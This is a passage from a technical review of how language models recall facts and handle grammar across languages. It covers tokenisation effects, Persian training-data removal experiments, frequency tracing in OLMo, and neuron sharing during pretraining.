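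Keeping only correct answers can make a model seem to share more of its recall process across languages than it does. Suppose a model recalls some Japanese facts by a route it also uses in English and others by a separate, weaker route. The filter would probably remove more of the facts recalled by the weaker route, because the model gets those wrong more often.

| Route | Facts | Answered correctly | Share of all facts | Share after filtering |
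|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with English | 200 | 160 | 20% | 80% |
| Japanese only | 800 | 40 | 80% | 20% |

A study of the 200 correct answers would find that recall is mostly shared, although the model uses the shared route for only a fifth of the facts. The bias would reverse if the separate route were more reliable. Lu and colleagues found that switching off English recall heads mainly harmed correct answers in other languages, which suggests that the shared route is more reliable.

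When few facts survive filtering, pairing them can make the sample look larger than it is. XGLM got 13 Hebrew facts right, but the full patching results of Fierro and colleagues include 962 English–Hebrew pairs for that model. Each Hebrew fact appears in about 74 pairs on average, so a percentage based on these pairs is much less certain than a sample of 962 would suggest.

### Split words in five languages

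Harrasse and colleagues studied how splitting words into tokens affects what happens inside a model. They trained four 12-layer GPT-2-style models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese web text. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. They trained a fifth model without English. All the models used the same tokeniser, so word splitting cannot explain the differences between them.

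To trace the computation, Harrasse and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $z_l$ lists the feature activations at layer $l$, the reconstructed MLP output at layer $n$ is

$$\hat{m}_n = \sum_{l \le n} W^{l \to n} z_l + b_n$$

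From the trained transcoder they built attribution graphs, which show how strongly each token and feature contributes to later features and to the prediction.

They also scored how evenly each feature is active across the languages. If language $k$ accounts for a share $p_k$ of the text sequences in which a feature is active, the feature's multilingual score is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k \ln p_k$$

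A feature active only in French text scores 0, and one equally common in all five languages scores 1. A feature split evenly between French and German scores ln 2/ln 5 ≈ 0.43.

In all the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the end. The model trained without English showed the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6, so shared middle layers do not require English as a hub. The smaller four-layer models, trained on translated children's stories, had similar scores in all layers. In the last layers of the larger models, a few features were active on much of the text in one language. Replacing these with another language's features made words in that language much more likely, though a fully correct answer usually needed further changes.

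A high score does not by itself show that a feature has the same function in every language, since a feature that responds to commas would also score close to 1. The attribution graphs are better evidence because they link middle-layer features to particular predictions, such as the word that follows a list of seasons. However, Harrasse and colleagues grouped the features in these graphs by hand and tested the groups by strengthening or weakening them in selected examples.

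The tokeniser treated Arabic and English differently even though each language had the same amount of training text. A morpheme is the smallest meaningful part of a word, such as "read" or "ing".

| Measure | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per word | 1.97 | 1.53 |
| Match between token and morpheme boundaries (0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Fragments without meaning | 89% | 58% |

In the Arabic graphs, layers up to layer 3 mostly reassembled words from their tokens. Arabic inputs still connected to the shared features in the middle layers, but more weakly. Across languages, the more the tokeniser split words, the weaker the connection from the input tokens to the features needed for the answer tended to be (correlation −0.82).

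This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Harrasse and colleagues do not state how many points it covers. If there is one point for each of the five languages, the p-value is about 0.09. They also measured the connection by comparing a token's initial vector with the direction the later features respond to. A fragment such as "taf" will almost inevitably score low, because its initial vector does not carry the word's meaning, which the early layers have yet to assemble. The low score does not show how much of the signal is still missing after those layers.

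Harrasse and colleagues' examples of failure help to separate the effect of splitting words into tokens from that of the amount of training text. When the model had to name the opposite of "men" in Arabic, the group of features for men and women was missing if English made up 90% of the text, but present if it made up 50% or less. The tokeniser was the same, so the cause was probably the amount of Arabic, which rose from 2.5% to 12.5%. The model trained on equal shares of each language failed to complete "Football, cycling, baseball are all" only in Arabic, and strengthening the features for sports produced the right answer. Harrasse and colleagues tried a range of strengths to find one that worked, so the result shows that those features can produce the answer, but not that splitting had weakened them.

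Equal shares do not fully separate the two causes either, because Arabic averages 1.97 tokens per word and English 1.53. The same number of tokens therefore contains about 22% fewer words in Arabic than in English.

### When shared tokens look like shared mechanisms

Tokenisation can hide what two languages have in common when it splits words, and exaggerate it when the languages share tokens. "Microsoft was founded by" and the Spanish "Microsoft fue fundada por" begin with the same name. In a GPT-type model, later tokens can't affect the name's vectors, so these are identical in both sentences at every layer. Any analysis of facts about the company at that position will therefore show perfect sharing between English and Spanish, whether or not the model processes the rest of the two sentences similarly.

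The same is true of knowledge editing. An English edit applied at the last token of "Microsoft" has nearly its full effect on the Spanish query, because the key is the same. This may partly explain why Ifergan and colleagues found that edits transfer best between languages that share a script. Such transfer would not show that the model links two different names for one company.

Shared answers cause a similar problem. Fierro and colleagues avoid it by leaving out pairs whose answers are spelled the same in both languages. For the answer "Berlin" in their example, this filter removed 125 of EuroLLM's 880 English–Spanish pairs but none of its 991 English–Korean pairs. The filter does not remove pairs whose subject has the same name in both languages.

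Shared tokens may also lead a model to develop genuinely shared representations during training. Studies disagree about how much they help. Boguraev and colleagues cite early work in which vocabulary overlap improved transfer between languages, and a 2023 study by Limisiewicz, Balhar and Mareček in which it could harm performance on syntax. They report that *False Friends Are Not Foes* (Kallini and colleagues, 2025) found that the benefit comes from how similar the shared tokens are in meaning, not from overlap alone. "London" would then help to link English and German more than "Gift", which means "poison" in German.

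For grammar, vocabulary overlap is hard to separate from typological distance because the two are correlated. Boguraev and colleagues measured overlap by comparing how often each token occurs in translations of the same 2,019 sentences, but they had too few languages to estimate each effect separately. Shared vocabulary may therefore explain part of the better transfer between grammatically similar languages.

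Shared vocabulary cannot be the whole explanation, because transfer between languages with different scripts also exceeded the controls. An English direction that works on Bulgarian sentences cannot depend on the two languages having the same words for "man" and "men". This shows that transfer is possible without shared words, but not how much weaker the transfer between English and Dutch would be if they had no words in common.

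### Remedies

Scoring the whole answer, as Kassner and colleagues do in mLAMA, removes the ambiguity of a first token such as "Ham". But they average the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, which can distort comparisons between languages when the score is used for localisation. If a patch raises the log-probability of the first token by 2 and leaves the rest unchanged, the score rises by 2 for the single token "Hamburg" but only by 1 for the two tokens "Ham" and "##bourg". Adding the log-probabilities gives a rise of 2 in both cases.

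Summed scores would also let researchers keep verbs such as "conocer". They could patch at the pronoun, where the prompts still match, and compare the probabilities of the full words "conozco" and "conoces". But the later tokens of a word depend partly on spelling, since "bourg" is a likely continuation of "Ham" whatever fact is being tested. Heads that help spell words would then appear in the map, especially in languages that the tokeniser splits heavily.

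When an article comes before the answer, Fierro and colleagues add it to the query so that the next token the model predicts belongs to the answer. In a language with grammatical gender, though, the article can rule out some possible answers, so the model may need less information from the subject.

When slots differ in length, Boguraev and colleagues combine the vectors of all the tokens in each slot before they intervene. This lets them compare "the men" with a translation that has more tokens, but it hides which token carries the information. If the combined vector is a simple average and only one of four tokens marks the plural, the signal shrinks to a quarter of its original strength.

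None of these methods shows how much of a difference between languages is due to splitting. Researchers could test this within English by giving a model the name "Hamburg" as "Ham" and "burg" and repeating the causal trace. If the peak moves by as many layers as it does between English and French, splitting is enough to explain the difference between the languages. Models rarely see familiar names split this way during training, so the test would probably overstate the effect. English names that the tokeniser already splits would avoid that problem, but they tend to be rarer, and the model may know less about them.

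Researchers can use Serbian to test the effect of shared tokens, because it is written in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. The same sentence in the two alphabets has the same words and grammar but almost no tokens in common. If a direction from Croatian, which uses the Latin alphabet, worked much better on the Latin version than on the Cyrillic one, grammar could not explain the difference. However, the training data may contain more Serbian text in one alphabet than in the other, which could produce the same result.

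## How much text the model saw in each language

When a bilingual model correctly answers in Persian where Albert Einstein died, it may have learned the fact from Persian text, or learned it from English text and transferred it. It may also have produced a plausible city based on his name. The answer is the same in all three cases, and it is hard to tell from the trained model which one applies. A difference between localisation results in English and Persian may therefore come from which language the model learned its facts in, not from how it processes the two languages. Researchers can separate these cases by controlling the training text.

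### Taking facts out of the Persian text

Oji and colleagues did this with SIFT (Stratified Intervention Facts for Transfer), a set of 500 fact triples in 20 relations. Of these, 386 are about globally known subjects and 114 about subjects from the Persian-speaking world. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 generated the candidate triples. A native speaker checked them, replaced the bad ones and wrote five Persian templates for each relation.

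The experiment started from a model with 572 million parameters that had read 187 billion tokens of English. Oji and colleagues trained copies of it on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, mixing in some English so that the model would not forget what it knew. The copies differed only in what the researchers had taken out of the Persian text. For the fact that Einstein worked in physics, they used three kinds of removal:

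- **Co-occurrence removal** deletes sentences that mention both Einstein and physics.
- **Subject removal** deletes every sentence that mentions Einstein.
- **Replacement** swaps every sentence about Einstein for a stock sentence that would be true of any person.

A fourth copy, the control, lost a similar amount of text at random but kept every sentence that contained a SIFT subject or object.

In the test, the model chooses between the right answer and four wrong ones. Random distractors are other answers from the same relation, so a model could guess that an Iranian poet was born in Iran just by recognising a Persian name. Hard distractors prevent this by offering other Iranian cities. For capitals, they include the country's largest city other than the capital and the capitals of neighbouring countries.

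| Persian training text | Persian text removed (%) | Right in Persian, hard distractors (%) | Right in Persian, random distractors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| Full corpus | 0 | 46.6 | 61.6 |
| Co-occurrence removal | 0.61 | 40.0 | 54.2 |
| Subject removal | 8.50 | 32.4 | 42.4 |
| Replacement | 8.09 | 28.0 | 35.2 |
| Random removal | 7.79 | 47.2 | 61.4 |

Random removal did no harm, so the drop after subject removal comes from the missing facts and not from the smaller corpus.

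Co-occurrence removal leaves too much behind because it misses facts that are spread across sentences. For example, it would keep "Einstein moved to Princeton. He had changed physics", since neither sentence contains both "Einstein" and "physics". The remaining text raised the model's Persian scores. Among facts that the model got wrong in English, and so could hardly have transferred, it still got 30.1% right in Persian after co-occurrence removal. After subject removal it got 24.4% right, almost the same as the model that had read no Persian (24.1%).

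### About a third of the gain

With hard distractors, Persian training raises accuracy from 26.0% to 46.6%, a gain of 20.6 points. With every mention of the subjects gone, the gain is 6.4 points:

$$\frac{32.4 - 26.0}{46.6 - 26.0} = \frac{6.4}{20.6} \approx 0.31$$

About a third of the gain therefore remains after the removal. The share is similar with random distractors (36%) and when the templates are questions instead of statements (32%), although the scores differ considerably.

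How much of this third is transfer depends on the floor. Let $Y$ be 1 if the model answers correctly in Persian, $X_e$ and $X_p$ indicate whether it could learn the fact from English and from Persian, and $M$ indicate whether shallow cues are available. Oji and colleagues want to know

$$E[Y \mid do(X_e{=}1, X_p{=}0, M{=}0)] - E[Y \mid do(X_e{=}0, X_p{=}0, M{=}0)]$$

where $do$ means that the researcher sets these values instead of observing them. Subject removal with hard distractors approximates the first term. The second would require a model that had never read the facts in English either, which they did not train. In their derivation they assume that such a model would guess, and so score 20%. That would put the surviving share at 12.4/26.6, or 47%. But the model without Persian already scores 26%, and even this floor may be too low, because 55 billion tokens of Persian can teach a model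 which answers are common without teaching it the facts. Training a model on Persian alone, with the subjects removed, would give a better floor. Oji and colleagues trained a Persian-only model, but on the full corpus, where it scored 35.0%.

The sample of 500 questions is also small for estimating transfer. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 6.4-point gain has a margin of error of about 5.6 points either way, so "a third" is a fair summary of the measurements but only a rough estimate of transfer.

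Splitting the facts by whether the model knows them in English gives firmer evidence of some transfer. After subject removal, the model correctly answered 39.9% of the facts it knew in English when tested in Persian, against 24.4% of the others. Before any Persian training, the figures were 27.5% and 24.1%. If the first group were just easier to guess, there should have been a similar gap before training.

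After subject removal, the model got 258 facts right in English and 103 of those right in Persian too. At the earlier rate of 27.5%, it would have got about 71 right without transfer, so only about 32 of the 103 count as transfer on this estimate. This makes transferred facts hard to localise, because a causal trace averaged over all 103 would mostly describe guesses.

The effect of removal also varied widely between relations. Accuracy fell from 96% to 48% when the model had to name a capital's country, and from 92% to 52% for continents. For places of death, accuracy was already very low with the full corpus, so it had little room to fall. With 25 facts per relation, a single fact changes these scores by four percentage points.

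The replacement model did worse than the subject-removal model, but with question templates it did better (31.1% against 28.2% with hard distractors). The ranking therefore depends on how the prompt is worded, and the lower score doesn't show that training on a name in uninformative sentences weakened the model's recall of facts learned from English.

### Famous in English

Transfer depends heavily on how often the English text mentions the subject. After subject removal, facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions transferred at about the floor rate. For subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions, the model correctly recalled in Persian 46% to 51% of the facts it knew in English. Frequent English mentions did not fully make up for the missing Persian text, since the model with the full Persian corpus reached 82% for subjects with one to ten million English mentions, compared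 with 51% after subject removal.

The median subject from the Persian-speaking world appears 284 times in the English text, compared with 196,000 times for the median general subject. With hard distractors, 41.5% of general facts transferred but only 25.0% of Persian-related ones. The second figure is based on only 24 facts, because the model knew just 21.1% of the 114 Persian-related facts in English. It got six of those 24 right in Persian. Persian-related facts fail to transfer mainly because the model never learned them in English.

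Accuracy after subject removal also rose with the subject's frequency in the *Persian* corpus, although the model was not trained on any of those sentences. Oji and colleagues attribute this to fame, since people and places that appear often in Persian texts tend to be common in English texts too. A fact's frequency in one language can therefore correlate with recall in that language even if the model learned nothing from that language.

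Persian and English have different scripts and share almost no vocabulary, so transfer between English and Spanish might be much stronger. The model is also small, and a larger one might transfer more, although Oji and colleagues cite earlier evidence that scale does little to improve transfer.

### Counting facts in a model's training text

OLMo-7B, an open and mostly English model, is one of the few models whose training text and intermediate versions are both public. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used these in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* to follow 1,197 KLAR facts in 12 languages through training. They estimated a fact's frequency by counting the documents that contain both its subject and its object.

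At the last checkpoint, the log frequency of a fact correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled it. The correlation was already strong after 30,000 of the 400,000 training steps. English accuracy reached about 80% by step 50,000 and hardly rose afterwards. Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Greek levelled off early, while Catalan, French, Spanish and Turkish kept improving. Because Greek is related to English and Turkish is not, Liu and colleagues conclude that script matters more here than language family.

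They then tried to predict recall from frequency alone, with a separate threshold for each language. In Arabic, the rule is that the model recalls a fact if at least 3,485 documents contain it. This is right for 83% of facts, and nearly all of the errors are the 209 facts below the threshold that the model recalls anyway. The 83% is weak support for frequency if few Arabic facts reach 3,485 documents, because a rule that always predicted failure would then do almost as well.

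Liu and colleagues attribute the model's recall of these 209 facts, and of similar ones in other languages, mainly to transfer from English. They found that the model's vectors for a query and its English version were more alike for these facts than for rare facts that it got wrong. This is consistent with transfer, but the vectors might also be alike simply because the model understands the query well. Many of the surprising successes also involve continents and religions, where a model can guess from a short list of answers. Liu and colleagues say that establishing causes would require changing the training text, which Oji and colleagues did for Persian.

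Frequency predicted recall least well in the four languages other than English that use the Latin alphabet, with accuracies of 60% to 64%. Liu and colleagues suggest that transfer from English weakens the relationship. Errors in the counts may also contribute, because "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in French and English, so a search for them matches documents in either language. Liu and colleagues checked for this problem and report that their findings hold.

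The total amount of text in a language is a much cruder predictor than the frequency of each fact. Zhao and colleagues found correlations of only 0.43 to 0.51 between the size of a language's Wikipedia and mBERT's mLAMA score in that language. The number of tokens in the answers had a stronger correlation with the score (−0.81). Japanese has a large Wikipedia, yet mBERT got only 1.3% of its facts right, compared with 16.9% in Italian and 12.1% in Afrikaans. On single-token answers, it scored 15.3% in both Japanese and Italian and 17.0% in Afrikaans. Much of the apparent gap in knowledge was therefore a problem with long answers, although the single-token answers differ between languages and Japanese has only 126 of them.

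### Separate at first, shared later

*Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* examines how languages come to share neurons as BLOOM trains. For 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", it scores each MLP neuron by how well its activation separates sentences that contain the concept from sentences that do not. The sentences are machine translations of the same English originals. Early in training, the 500 best neurons in one language overlapped little with the 500 best in another. By the end, two languages shared about 83 of the 500 in BLOOM-560M, compared with two or three expected by chance. Most of the shared neurons were in layers 10 to 17 of 24.

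The researchers also activated neurons they had identified using Spanish sentences and let the model write without a prompt. At step 10,000 it wrote mostly in Spanish, often about the concept. At step 400,000 the text still tended to fit the concept but was mostly in English. Neurons identified using Swahili sentences never led to Swahili text. Because it had no prompt, the model may have defaulted to its most common language. The result suggests that the neurons identified using Spanish sentences no longer specify Spanish, but it does not suggest that the model represents the concept in English.

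*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) suggests that transfer between languages is decided much earlier. Its models all recalled facts perfectly in the language they had learned them in, but their recall in another language ranged from 40% to 100%. Recall across languages was good only if a model had formed a joint representation of the facts early in training. Models that learned to tell the languages apart before they learned the facts kept separate representations.

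The two accounts are hard to reconcile if they describe the same process, since BLOOM starts with separate representations and merges them later, but they may describe different processes. The concept of an earthquake appears in thousands of contexts during training, so its representations can merge over time, whereas a particular fact may appear only a few times. Nobody seems to have tracked both concepts and facts through training in the same model.

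More text does not guarantee sharing either. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) trained bilingual models on invented facts, so fame and earlier exposure could not explain the results. It scored sharing from 0% (fully separate languages) to about 100% (everything shared). English and Arabic scored 0.9% on one set of facts and 1.3% on another. Even two copies of English, which have the same grammar, scored no better than zero when the model treated them as different languages. Tying the starting vectors of their words together raised the score on the first set to 8.6%, 82.7% and 99.0% at tying strengths of 20%, 50% and 99.9%. The obstacle in that case was the lack of shared tokens, which neither balanced data nor similar grammar would have fixed.

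### Whether grammar needs as much text

A rule of grammar appears in text far more often than any one fact. Suppose a corpus has a million sentences, half of which show a verb agreeing with its subject, and five of which mention the capital of Burkina Faso. With a tenth of the text, the model still sees about 50,000 examples of agreement but may see no mention of the capital. Having little text in a language should therefore hurt a model's grammar much less than its knowledge of facts.

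Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*. They trained small GPT-2-style models, each on one of 15 first languages, and added English at the start or after a quarter, half or three quarters of the training. If the mixed batches were half English, English made up only a quarter of the training for models that started it halfway through. Models that started English a quarter or halfway through chose the grammatical sentence in more than 70% of English minimal pairs, compared with about 77% for models trained only on English and 50% for guessing. SIFT and these minimal pairs are too different to compare directly, but a loss of at most seven points is modest given how much less English text these models saw.

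The amount and timing of English affected which languages helped. Issam and colleagues counted the pairs that a bilingual model got wrong and an English-only model got right. When English was present from the start, this count was only weakly and non-significantly correlated with the grammatical distance between English and the first language (an absolute correlation of 0.37). When English was introduced three quarters of the way through, the correlation was 0.74, with more errors for more distant languages. All 15 models had the same amount of English at each stage, so the amount alone cannot explain why distant languages did worse.

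They then identified the neurons that responded most strongly to grammatical English sentences and counted how many each pair of models shared. With balanced training, models with similar first languages shared no more of these neurons than models with dissimilar ones. When English came later, models with more similar first languages shared more neurons, with correlations between language distance and sharing of −0.23 to −0.26. The correlation reached −0.37 when each English sentence followed its translation into the first language. English-only models showed no such pattern. Issam and colleagues corrected for the overlap between untrained models.

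This is an effect of the first language on how a model organises *English*, not a comparison of English and Finnish neurons within one model. The correlations are also weak, since a value of −0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation. The 105 pairs come from only 15 languages, so the usual p-values overstate the evidence. As with attention heads, matching neurons across models makes sense only if the models start from the same random weights. Issam and colleagues describe their models as independently initialised but use untrained models with matching seeds as a control, so it is unclear how far a neuron in one model corresponds to the same neuron in another.

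Delaying English both reduces its share and gives the first language a head start. Issam and colleagues separated these effects by training models on the same unequal amounts of text but mixing the languages from the beginning. The first language then had less influence, both helpful and harmful, when its translation preceded the English sentence. Order therefore matters as well as quantity, so two languages with equal shares of a training corpus could still differ in influence if the developers added one of them late.

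The design of *Double Trouble* (2026) would help with a related problem. A bilingual model trained for as long as an English-only one gets less English text, and one given the same amount of English gets more training overall. The study compares models matched on total training and models matched on the amount of English, with both shared and separate English documents. In its strictest comparison for the amount of English, both models are trained on about 50 million tokens of different English text, and only the bilingual one is trained on another 50 million in a second language. Differences in how they represent English then cannot come from the amount of English, but they could come from the extra training.

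There is less evidence from existing multilingual models. Boguraev and colleagues found that the amount of training text was only weakly related to the transfer of number directions, but more clearly related to transfer for pronoun gender. No study covered here removes agreement from one language's training text the way Oji and colleagues removed facts, so the contrast between grammar and facts is plausible but has not been tested directly.

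### Comparing languages with unequal coverage

A language can look closer to English simply because the model was trained on less text in that language. Suppose a model gets 100 facts right in French and 100 in Swahili. It learned 90 of the French facts from French text but only 30 of the Swahili facts from Swahili text, and it learned the rest from English text. If the facts learned from English use the same neurons as they do in English, and the others do not, Swahili will share neurons with English for 70% of its facts, while French will for only 10%.

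The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Zhao and colleagues found that the neurons for facts in languages with little text were more active and in shallower layers than those for well-covered languages. They suggest that the model has not built up the same hierarchy of knowledge in these languages. Another possibility is that the facts differ, and that more of mBERT's right answers in these languages are guesses from names. Such guesses may not need deep layers.

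Comparing frequent and rare facts within Italian would help decide between these explanations. If rare Italian facts also depend on shallower layers, a difference between Italian and Albanian may reflect how often the facts appear in the training text rather than the languages themselves. A comparison across languages should then match facts by their frequency in each language, not just use the same facts in both. Test sets make this harder because their triples in poorly covered languages tend to be about famous entities.

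The SIFT models, which Oji and colleagues have released, offer a more direct test. Researchers could find the attention heads that matter for a relation in English, switch them off, and ask about the same facts in Persian, in both the subject-removal model and the model that read the full Persian corpus. In the subject-removal model, a right answer has to come from English or from a guess. If transferred facts use the English heads, switching these off should do more damage in that model than in the other. The test would need many more facts than the current 500, of which only about 32 seem to have transferred.

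For grammar, matching individual items matters less than checking that the model has learned the rule. Harrasse and colleagues' most English-heavy model lacked some Arabic features, which shows how a lack of data can look like a language-specific mechanism. Low overlap between English and a poorly covered language is informative only if the model handles the construction about equally well in both. Even then, its training data may have shaped which components it uses, as happened for English in Issam and colleagues' models.
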